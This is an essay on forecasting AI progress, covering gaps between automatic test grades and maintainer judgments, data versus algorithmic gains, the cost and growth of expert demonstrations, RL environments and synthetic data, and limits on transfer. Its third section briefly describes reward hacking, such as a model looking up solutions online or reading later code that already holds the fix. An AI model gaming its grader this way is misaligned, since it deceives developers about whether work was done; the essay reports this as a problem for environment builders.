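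Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and others did not fix the problem. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the newest one dates from September 2025 and each had a single attempt with no chance to revise. METR also found signs that the gap was widening over time, but these were weak when it considered only the leading model at each date.

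A test grade can carry much less information about whether a patch is acceptable than about whether it passes the tests. Suppose a model passes the tests on half its attempts, and maintainers would accept half of the passing patches and none of the failing ones. The grade then carries 1 bit about whether a patch passes. Before the grade, the uncertainty about acceptance is H(0.25) = 0.81 bits. Afterwards it is zero for a failure and 1 bit for a pass, which averages 0.5 bits. The grade therefore supplies only 0.31 bits about acceptability, which is what the developers care about.

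More practice won't correct errors of this kind, since the model learns whatever earns the reward. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key test of a good environment. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score without doing the task, such as by looking up the solution online or reading a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking, which adds to the cost of each environment.

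Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

### Better data or better methods

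Gains in software efficiency come from better data as well as better algorithms, and the usual estimates cannot separate the two. A timelines model needs an estimate of data's share of the gains to predict how much software progress would slow if data stopped improving.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that better data accounts for a large part of the improvement usually credited to algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to larger datasets targeted at the skills developers wanted. He admits that he has no detailed evidence. Patel makes a related argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and he thinks rivals catch up so quickly because they can collect training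 data from a competitor's public model but cannot copy its training tricks.

Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's account of software progress, finds Millidge's case persuasive but incomplete. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But some estimates of software progress try to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still find very fast progress. In favour of data, Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that work better at larger scale.

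The case for methods comes mainly from *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which MIT FutureTech researchers trained language models with older and newer designs and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. At 10^15 operations, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older design it replaced. At 3×10^16 operations it was 26 times more efficient, and extending the curves to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000. Most of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The other innovations they tested added less than 10-fold in total. On this account, much of what looks like progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as compute increases. Ho objects that the largest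 experiments used 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The study also measures how well models predict text, which may miss the gains that better data brings on practical tasks.

Millidge had proposed a direct test, in which researchers would train old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind. The team took a published recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

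The gains from data and from the training recipe are harder to separate than that figure suggests. Using the newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so they must overlap. The training budget was also more than a million times smaller than that of a leading model. The team suspects that filtering matters most for small models, because large ones have the capacity for lower-quality text, and that the main benefit of new methods was to make very large training runs possible. Most of the datasets were selections from the same web archive, so developers cannot repeat this kind of improvement indefinitely. The experiment did not cover reinforcement learning.

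Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a rougher method and gets a more even split. Training nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold drop could come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Data would then account for about 45% of the non-hardware gain on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes has never trained a language model and offers these factors as a plausible breakdown, not a measurement.

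The experiment is better evidence than both Millidge's comparison and Byrnes's breakdown, and it favours data, but only for small models and easy tests. A forecaster could reasonably start with a data share of about one-half to two-thirds and allow for a much wider range at the frontier. Forethought gives no figure but thinks better data quite plausibly explains a large fraction of the measured gains.

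### Trends in sample efficiency

If better data explains most of the gains, models may not have become much better at learning from a given amount of it. Patel doubts that they have. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Larger models learn more from each token, but he calculates from the Chinchilla scaling law that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for the same loss only about 10-fold. The re-fitted constants give a similar reduction of seven- or eightfold. With those constants, the data term accounts for just under half of a well-balanced model's loss above the irreducible error. Infinitely many parameters would remove the rest, so the data term could slightly more than double without raising the total loss.

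*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reply to comparisons of this kind, splits the gap into several factors and argues that how much each one matters depends on the comparison. People start a task with knowledge from evolution and years of experience. Developers, limited by hardware, train fairly small models on enormous datasets. The brain also seems to plan and practise within an internal model of the world, a kind of learning that developers have not yet applied to language models. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues illustrates the value of prior knowledge. People finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies so that players could not guess their purpose. Children also receive sights, sounds and touch along with words, and counting these could make their total data as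 large as a language model's. Byrnes answers in the comments that people who are blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else despite receiving far less sensory data. He adds that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years gaining general experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

Both sides compare models with people at one point in time, which gives no rate of improvement. The recipe gains in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment allow a rough estimate of that rate. They reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold over six years. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, the text needed falls with the square root of compute, so data efficiency improved about 1.9-fold, or 11% a year. At that rate, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about a century. The estimate relies on a small-scale experiment and assumes that researchers keep making the same kind of improvement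 rather than finding a different way for machines to learn.

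## Estimating how fast new training data can be made

Public text built up over decades, and developers can only use it up. Expert demonstrations, reinforcement learning environments and examples written by models are different, because companies make them to order and can make more next year than this year. A forecaster can estimate their growth the way one would for any manufactured good:

N = S × q ÷ P

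The number of usable new items made in a year (N) is the spending on them (S) divided by the cost of making one (P), multiplied by the share that passes quality checks (q). If spending triples while the cost per item rises by half, production doubles. There is fair evidence on spending, some on the cost per item, and very little on the share that passes.

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, compared with tens of billions on compute, according to Transformer. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic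 bought environments at the rate it had discussed, they cost about $500 million in that half-year, or roughly 8% of the compute figure. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but the estimate covers every kind of data and gives no separate figure for environments.

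### Expert demonstrations

Data suppliers sold simpler work before they sold demonstrations by specialists. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at the supplier Mercor, recalls in 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the data trade, that workers once sorted spam or marked stop signs in photographs. Mercor now recruits people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard to write out solutions and set the marking criteria, then checks their work and sells the result. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that the contracts typically last at least three months and that the same people often write the tasks and grade the model's answers.

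People in the trade told 硅星人 that a record of a user's actions in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of professional work for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). One model-training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model fairly strong in a narrow field. At $1,500 each, those examples would cost $15 million to $150 million per field. GDPval, OpenAI's test built from real professional tasks, covers 44 occupations. Buying enough examples for one narrow field in each occupation would cost $660 million to $6.6 billion, which the largest developers could afford over a few years.

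The same figures give a rough idea of the labour involved. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information on the company's accounts. At that share, the price of a $1,500 record covers ten hours of work at $100 an hour. A field that needs 100,000 records would take a million hours, or about 500 people working full-time for a year, and 44 fields would take 22,000 people. The website AI Productivity, a weaker source, puts Mercor's active contractors at more than 30,000. But an occupation contains many narrow fields, so the labour needed could be many times greater.

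Developers also need new material each time they buy data. 硅星人 reports that a developer can rework 100,000 purchased legal examples into perhaps 300,000, but the supplier can hardly sell it the same material again and has to move to another branch of law. Suppliers are likely to cover the cheapest and most familiar branches first, which should raise P over time.

Quality is hard to check because the buyer wants the expert's judgment and cannot easily tell whether a record contains it. A researcher at a smaller AI company asked Barber and Denain how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't using a language model to do the work. Some suppliers reportedly had experts put their names to data that a model had written. 硅星人 found that by late 2026 developers had begun training models with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helped, and had blacklisted suppliers whose data was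 poor. These tests should raise q in the long run, but for now spending overstates how much useful data developers are getting.

### Reinforcement learning environments

Environments for programming are the cheapest to make in bulk, because developers can automate most of the work. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks described by Kourabi and Patel, started from 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to open-source projects. Its developers kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the human fix, and the fix made every such test pass without breaking anything else. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting number.

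SWE-smith avoids most of this waste. It uses a language model to install a working project and plant bugs in it, then keeps each bug that breaks at least one existing test. The two methods can draw on the same projects, and Kourabi and Patel think leading developers do something close to combining them. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Private code is more valuable because no model has been trained on it, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their code.

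Office work takes much more effort to simulate. 硅星人 gives the example of a manager who writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week. To practise this task, a model needs a simulated company with messages, a calendar and a booking system, where each email it sends changes what happens next. The simulation must also reset after each attempt. Some suppliers look for the records of bankrupt companies to fill these simulations, and one wants firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. Many still sell fixed recordings of steps a person chose, so a model that tries another route gets no realistic response.

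Simulated software often costs less per task than its price suggests, because a single replica can support hundreds of tasks. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and say OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, the website copy costs $100 a task and the Slack replica $1,500. Writing a task and its grader usually costs another $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. Exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as ones that let the supplier sell the same material to competitors, so part of the industry's spending goes to keeping data from rivals.

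Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in compute per task. Including compute, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, only about 70% more, so a developer short of compute has good reason to pay for quality. At these prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, but training on them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. The upper figure is about the same as Anthropic's reported rate of compute spending on all training, research and internal work in early 2026, which suggests that the company couldn't make good use of $1 billion worth of $200 tasks.

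Environments also become less useful for training as a model improves, since it learns little from a task it nearly always solves. A developer can reuse the software and feed records of earlier attempts into later training, but must keep buying harder tasks. Quality checks have to catch graders that reward the wrong thing and tasks that nobody could complete. One check is to have a second expert attempt the task without seeing the answer. For work that no simple test can grade, experts write a rubric, or list of criteria. A rubric for one task can have more than a hundred items, according to 硅星人. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. It had chosen those problems because models often failed them.

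### Whether money can overcome the shortage of experts

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise is the main limit on making them. He gave the example of an environment that trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Only a few specialists are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks. He warned that companies that try to scale up too fast will produce "slop". Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of data bottlenecks, expects supply to grow to meet demand, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way".

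Davidson's argument is stronger for ordinary professional work. Mercor raised another $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), so suppliers can raise money to recruit experts. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, whereas a general shortage of experts should have raised contractors' pay and lowered the margin. This isn't conclusive, because Mercor may have raised its prices. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats the company's claim that its network includes more than five million experts, but that figure probably reflects registrations more than the number of people who can write a good task.

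McIntyre's point holds for the most valuable data. AI Productivity reports pay ranging from $16 an hour, after a pay cut, for labelling work on a Meta project to $250 an hour for a dermatologist. Falling pay at one end and high pay at the other suggest that shortages are concentrated among specialists. Mahapatra, whose company profits from finding experts, told 硅星人 that finding them has become hard. A good Python programmer is no longer enough, because developers want someone whose work shows how to connect several business systems. Earlier in the year, a founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, and that the hard part was managing them and controlling quality.

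Money can ease a shortage of supervisors over time by training more of them and paying for better checking tools, but no budget can quickly produce another hundred of the world's best security researchers. Suppliers are also automating some of their own work. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). A reasonable forecast would therefore assume that more spending produces more data on ordinary professional tasks after a lag of months, and that data on skills only a few hundred people have grows much more slowly. AI research may be one of those skills, so McIntyre's objection matters more for the arrival of the automated coder and its successors than for office work.

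### Data that models generate

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. It costs little besides compute, and it is most useful when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Transformer describes the procedure for mathematics, in which a model generates a large supply of problems and solutions and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. Let p be the share of the model's attempts that are correct, and e the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts by mistake. If the checker accepts every correct attempt, the share of correct examples in the final dataset is

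p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e)

Suppose the model succeeds 2% of the time. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, the resulting dataset is 95% correct. At one in a hundred, it is 67% correct, and at one in five, which might be realistic for judging a business plan, it is 9% correct. Harder tasks therefore need more accurate checkers. At a 2% success rate, the developer also needs an average of 50 attempts per correct solution.

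Distillation, another common use of synthetic data, needs no checker. Large developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their best models, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled its models without permission. According to Transformer, training on another company's outputs can multiply a smaller company's compute several times over. But distillation mostly brings a weaker model closer to the level of a stronger one, so it does little for a developer whose model is already the best.

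Models can gradually lose rare information when each one learns only from the unfiltered output of the one before, a problem researchers call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and each new model trains on 10,000 documents written by its predecessor, which reproduces the frequencies it saw. The first set of generated documents has a 37% chance of omitting the fact. Once the fact is missing, no later model can learn it, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Common facts survive, so the models may still look fine on average.

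Keeping the original human documents in every training set prevents this loss. If each round mixes them equally with generated ones, the fact never falls below half its original frequency. That fits Forethought's observation that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture with some human data. Davidson gives no figures for the gap. Filtering the output well also reduces the risk of collapse, because the checker adds information that the model didn't have. The risk is greatest in subjects with little human data and no good way to check the output.

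Even when synthetic data is good, making it varied enough can take a lot of work. An AI that invented a new technique would have to write many tutorials and programs that use it in different settings, because the next model wouldn't learn much from a single paper. Sceptics also argue that in less structured parts of the economy, a model can't generate realistic data about a workplace until it understands the workplace, and can't understand the workplace until it has the data.

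Some people guess that developers use around 20% of their compute to generate data. For Anthropic, 20% of $5.93 billion would be about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice what it would have spent on environments at the rate it had discussed. Developers can scale up data generation faster than other sources of training data, because it grows with their supply of chips.

### The human-quality ceiling

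Developers have improved training data largely by getting closer to the best that people can do. They filtered out poor web pages, then paid for better demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Developers can't collect demonstrations better than any expert could give, so they must find a way to make them.

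One way to make new training data is to let a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train it to produce the improved answer quickly. The improved model can think for longer again and produce even better answers, a cycle known as iterated distillation and amplification. Each round uses scarce compute, and the method works only if longer thinking gives better answers.

Reinforcement learning already exceeds human ability in some areas because graders can reward results without specifying how to achieve them. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and became far stronger than any person. The people who build environments today can likewise set problems they couldn't solve, provided they can recognise a solution. For example, a developer can ask for faster software than any programmer has written, since speed is easy to measure. Judging whether a research plan is better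 than the best scientist's is much harder, so human ability probably still limits training there.

Davidson argues that passing the ceiling causes a one-time slowdown and does not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive generations of AI would otherwise take 6, 4 and 2.7 months to develop. If harder data work makes each take 50% longer, they take 9, 6 and 4 months. Each generation still takes less time than the last, although the total rises from about 13 months to 19. The argument depends on the slowdown being the same for every generation. If checking gets harder each time, so that development times are multiplied by 1, 1.5 and 2.25, all three generations take 6 months and the acceleration disappears. Davidson argues that the slowdown should be about equal at every stage, but he has no measurement of it.

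He also points out that data in many areas has been close to the ceiling for some time. If software progress hasn't slowed there, the effect is probably small. This test is useful but hard to run now because developers have been spending more on reinforcement learning over the same period, which could hide a slowdown.

### Growth rates for a forecast

Data production has to grow as fast as compute. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the share spent on generating data stays constant, spending on synthetic data grows at the same rate.

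Expert data seems to be growing more slowly. According to 茄子, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, about twice its pace in January, and the company expected to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year. That forecast implies twofold annual growth from June to December and 2.8-fold growth over all of 2026. But some of this growth was business taken from rivals. Several other developers mostly stopped buying from Scale AI, which had earned over $1.4 billion in 2024, after Meta took a large stake in it. 硅星人 cites 2024 revenue of about $1.2 billion for Surge AI, another large supplier, and Kourabi and Patel put Surge's revenue at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2026.

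Adding together the revenue of Scale, Surge and Mercor gives a much lower estimate. Scale and Surge earned about $2.6 billion in 2024. By mid-2026, Mercor and Surge had about $3 billion in revenue between them, and the three would have had $4.4 billion if Scale had kept all its old revenue. Over two years, that is growth of 1.1- to 1.3-fold a year. This is a low estimate because it leaves out smaller suppliers and the developers' own data teams, which several companies have been expanding. A central value of twofold growth a year seems reasonable.

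Nobody publishes a count of reinforcement learning environments. The best clue comes from *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), in which Scale AI's head of product for environments says that reinforcement learning grew from less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months. That implies fourfold growth a year, but the share can at most double again, so this pace can't continue through share alone. Developers also need compute to use each task, so it would be wasteful for the number of tasks to grow much faster than compute spending. A range of two- to fourfold growth a year covers both considerations.

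These rates make it possible to estimate how long a shortage might last. Mercor, which profits if the need is large, told 硅星人 that the leading developers have only 2% to 5% of the data they need. If that target stays fixed, the waiting-time formula used for public text gives 4.3 to 5.6 years to reach it if the stock doubles every year, and 2.7 to 3.6 years if it triples. The target could shrink if models learn more efficiently, or grow as developers attempt more kinds of work, so these estimates are more useful for checking a forecast than for predicting a date.

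The rates in the table are annual growth in spending. The number of items grows more slowly than spending where tasks are becoming more elaborate. Forecasters should widen the ranges further to allow for unmeasured changes in quality.

| Route | Growth per year | Limiting factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | About 2-fold (range 1.1 to 2.8) | Top specialists and people to check their work | High: revenue figures cover a few suppliers, and some growth is lost business from rivals |
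| RL environments | 2- to 4-fold | Reliable graders, and compute to train on the tasks | Very high: no count of environments exists |
| Data generated by models | 3- to 4-fold | Compute where answers are easy to check, and a reliable checker elsewhere | Moderate for volume, very high for how much it teaches |

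## Judging whether some data can only come from the real world

Developers can buy demonstrations or generate examples only where some person or model already knows how to do the work and can tell whether it went well. Other data comes only from people doing the work for real, and a bigger budget cannot produce it faster than the work gets done. If most valuable skills depend on this second kind of data, gaps in coverage will delay transformative AI more than too little data or poor data quality will. Sceptics have argued this by pointing to how long real projects take, how customers decide what counts as success, and the history of self-driving cars.

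### Projects that last for months

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by forecasters who went on to build the AI Futures Model, predicted that an AI as good as a leading company's best programmers, and much faster, would arrive in March 2027. The forecasters assumed that this AI would have to manage projects that take a person about six months. Critics objected that almost no data shows how anyone manages projects that long.

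They thought the missing data was a record of everything a person read, tried, got wrong and changed on the way to a result. A research paper leaves most of this out, as does a finished Excel model. An AI model trained on finished papers can learn how a review of earlier work leads to an experiment, but the papers show much less of how one failed experiment suggested the next.

These records would also be far longer than ordinary training documents. An engineer who reads parts of 100 papers, keeps track of 20,000 lines of code and runs several experiments a day might take in 2 to 3 million tokens over six months, while a typical training document has a few thousand. The critics compared training on such short documents to teaching a model with three-word phrases, which would never show it how a paragraph fits together. They thought collecting the records by hand could push back forecast dates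 by a few years to several decades.

The lower end looks more likely for programming. The AI 2027 forecasters expected companies to pay about 20,000 people to record themselves doing long tasks. If each person recorded one six-month project, there would be 20,000 examples, within the range that 硅星人's source thought enough for a narrow field. At an assumed $200,000 a year per person, the recordings would cost $2 billion. The largest developers could pay that for programming but not for hundreds of occupations. A six-month record would also still take six months to make. Old company archives are available sooner, but many of them document projects that failed.

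The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a model can learn long projects only from long examples. Much of a software project is a chain of short tasks that a model can practise separately and connect by keeping notes, and models have completed longer coding tasks since 2025. But short examples cannot show how an early decision, such as which research question to pursue, turns out months later. Projects contain few such decisions, but in research and management they often matter most.

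### Success that only customers can judge

Reed accepts that AI companies may automate their own research. He doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers could then teach itself most other work, because models seem to learn one skill at a time, by practising it. He cites an account by Mechanize in which an engineer spends about a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. At that pace, 1,000 engineers could correct 100,000 failures in about two years, so the labour is affordable. But they would first need to know what the failures are, and for most jobs nobody finds out until a model attempts the work.

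Reed also asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and even ten billion hours is five million people working full-time for a year. He thinks most occupations are now where programming would have been without the internet, so he expects little help from better sample efficiency.

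Reed argues that developers who simulate the missing practice, for example by training a model in a simulated restaurant, only find out whether the model has got better at the simulation. This problem already affects programming, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed automatic tests. He calls the likely result a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

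Reed adds a more speculative point, which he traces to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products, so some of the data doesn't exist until a product is on sale, and a simulator can't copy it before then. In a footnote, Reed credits Herbie Bradley with a related worry, that the tasks in the economy may change as companies deploy AI, so that developers can't prepare a model for the next task without having deployed the previous model.

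The argument about preferences is right, but it proves less than Reed needs. A human entrepreneur doesn't know in advance how the market will respond either. She relies on general skill, launches the product and adjusts. An AI could match her without any data that she lacks, and would need deployment mainly to do much better. How long this takes depends on how quickly results come back. An online shop can compare two versions of a page in a day, while a restaurant may need months to find out whether it has regular customers. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test.

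### The comparison with self-driving cars

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known sceptics of rapid AI-driven change, have used self-driving cars as a case study. According to Transformer's summary, developers followed a self-play path similar to AlphaZero's, but it took decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits slowed every round of learning. Sceptics expect similar delays in other work in the physical world.

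Part of the delay comes from having to show that a system is reliable enough. Suppose human drivers make a fatal mistake once in a million hours. A self-driving system would have to drive about three million hours without a fatal mistake before its developers could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would take 125 days to do that, and a major change to the software could mean starting again. For a task where one error in a hundred is acceptable, 300 attempts without an error would give the same confidence.

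Driving is a much better comparison for surgery or running a power grid than for drafting a contract, where a person can check the result before anyone relies on it. It is also weak evidence about how much data a better learner would need, since teenagers learn to drive in hours. Regulators already know how people behave, which is partly why they let teenagers drive after a short test.

### Davidson's reply

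Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's analysis that these objections confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use the same ability to study string theory.

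Davidson expects automated researchers to use a software intelligence explosion to find an algorithm that learns from very little data. They would develop it on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, then test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software, playing World of Warcraft or working with old government computer systems. An algorithm that worked on all of these would probably work on real jobs too, and the company developing it could test it on a few.

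He sees several ways models could learn from less data. One is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its input without changing its parameters. This is already much more sample-efficient than training, and he thinks it would improve greatly if models could accumulate internal representations instead of only words. Models could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data, or researchers could find an entirely new design. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency.

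The real-world data would then take little time to gather. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce

1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 ≈ 333 years of experience

Where only one person does a particular job, an AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice, which would take longer.

Whether 333 years of recordings is enough depends on how efficiently the model learns. If a person takes one to five years to learn the job, the recordings contain 67 to 333 times as much experience as a person needs, and a model could learn from them if it needed no more than that. Patel estimated that models now need at least 50,000 times as much data as a person, so sample efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 150 to 750. The comparison is loose, because he counted the words a child hears and reads, not working hours.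 At 11% a year, the rate estimated from past training recipes, this improvement would take roughly 50 to 65 years. Davidson's timetable therefore depends on the intelligence explosion producing a model that learns much more efficiently.

The recordings would also be 1,000 separate four-month stretches. Recording more people would add variety, but no recording would follow a decision for longer than four months. Reed described another problem to Transformer. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect the first round of training to fail, and researchers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Three rounds of four months would take a year, not counting the work between rounds.

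### Choosing an algorithm without real problems

Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers try 1,000 candidate algorithms and keep the one with the best score on digital tasks. If scores on digital and real tasks both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected advantage on real tasks, in standard deviations, is

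ρ × 3.24

because the best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.8 the advantage is 2.6. With ρ = 0.3 it is about 1.0, which is less than the 1.5 the researchers would get by testing just ten candidates on real work. A weak correlation therefore wastes most of a large search, but the search is useless only if the correlation is zero. Adding more varied tasks to the test, including a few real ones, should raise ρ.

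The best direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had a computer search for the rule by which agents learn instead of designing it by hand. They represented the rule as a neural network, used it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and repeatedly adjusted it to improve the agents' results. A rule discovered on 57 Atari video games performed well on two unfamiliar collections of games. The researchers then added those collections to the search to produce a second rule, and tested both rules on three further games with very different displays and controls, including the puzzle game Sokoban.

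The result supports Davidson, since agents trained with a rule found in some environments did well in others. It also gives Reed some support, because the rules improved as the researchers used more environments and made them more varied and complex. Every environment was a game that had a clear score and that an agent could restart at will. The experiment does not show whether a search on such games would find an algorithm that learns from late or ambiguous results, which is the case Davidson and Reed disagree about.

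Davidson's historical precedents have a similar limit. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a definite winner, and a computer can simulate them perfectly, so AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed. The Transformer carried over to images and robot control, but developers had to supply data for each, and robotics is still short of it. Both cases show that an algorithm can work in a new field when practice is plentiful, but Davidson needs one that can do so with little practice.

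Human learning is a better precedent, because people can learn new fields from little data. Reed can answer that people evolved this ability over a very long time by facing real problems, with delayed rewards, rivals and physical danger. Davidson can answer that none of those problems involved algebra, and that AI companies will deliberately aim for transfer and measure it, which evolution never did. The human case suggests that such an algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could find it from inside a data centre.

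### How far trained skills transfer

Davidson concedes that trained networks transfer poorly. The size of this problem matters a great deal before any intelligence explosion, while developers still rely on present methods. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 openly released models with the same models before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on subjects the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on others, but results varied widely. One coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points both in its field and outside it. Five of the 18 did better outside their field than within it.

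Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that depend more on knowledge. No copy improved significantly on the two fields it wasn't trained on, taken together. Training on mathematics helped with code, but the mathematics and code copies both got worse at questions on subjects such as law, finance and medicine. The gap between trained and untrained fields widened as training went on.

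Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, show the same pattern. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models in one of five environments at a time, including a simulated web shop and household, and tested them in all five. Averaged over both models, success rose by about 46 percentage points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others, so about 7% of the gain carried over. Transfer within a single environment was strong. For example, training on only the easier web-shop tasks raised one model's success on the harder ones by 60 points. Training on several environments in turn also worked well, and the models lost little of their earlier skills.

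How well training in one environment transfers to others may depend on things other than realism. In experiments at Meta, reported in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid, helped more with a simulated science laboratory than training on household tasks that look much more like laboratory work. Training transferred better from environments that gave the model more information to process and required longer planning. Adding irrelevant details to the model's observations also helped. These results are encouraging for developers who rely on simulation. But as training in one environment continued, performance in the others usually fell, and the researchers' techniques for improving transfer mostly limited the decline. In the simulated laboratory, reinforcement learning made almost no progress until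 the researchers trained the model on expert demonstrations.

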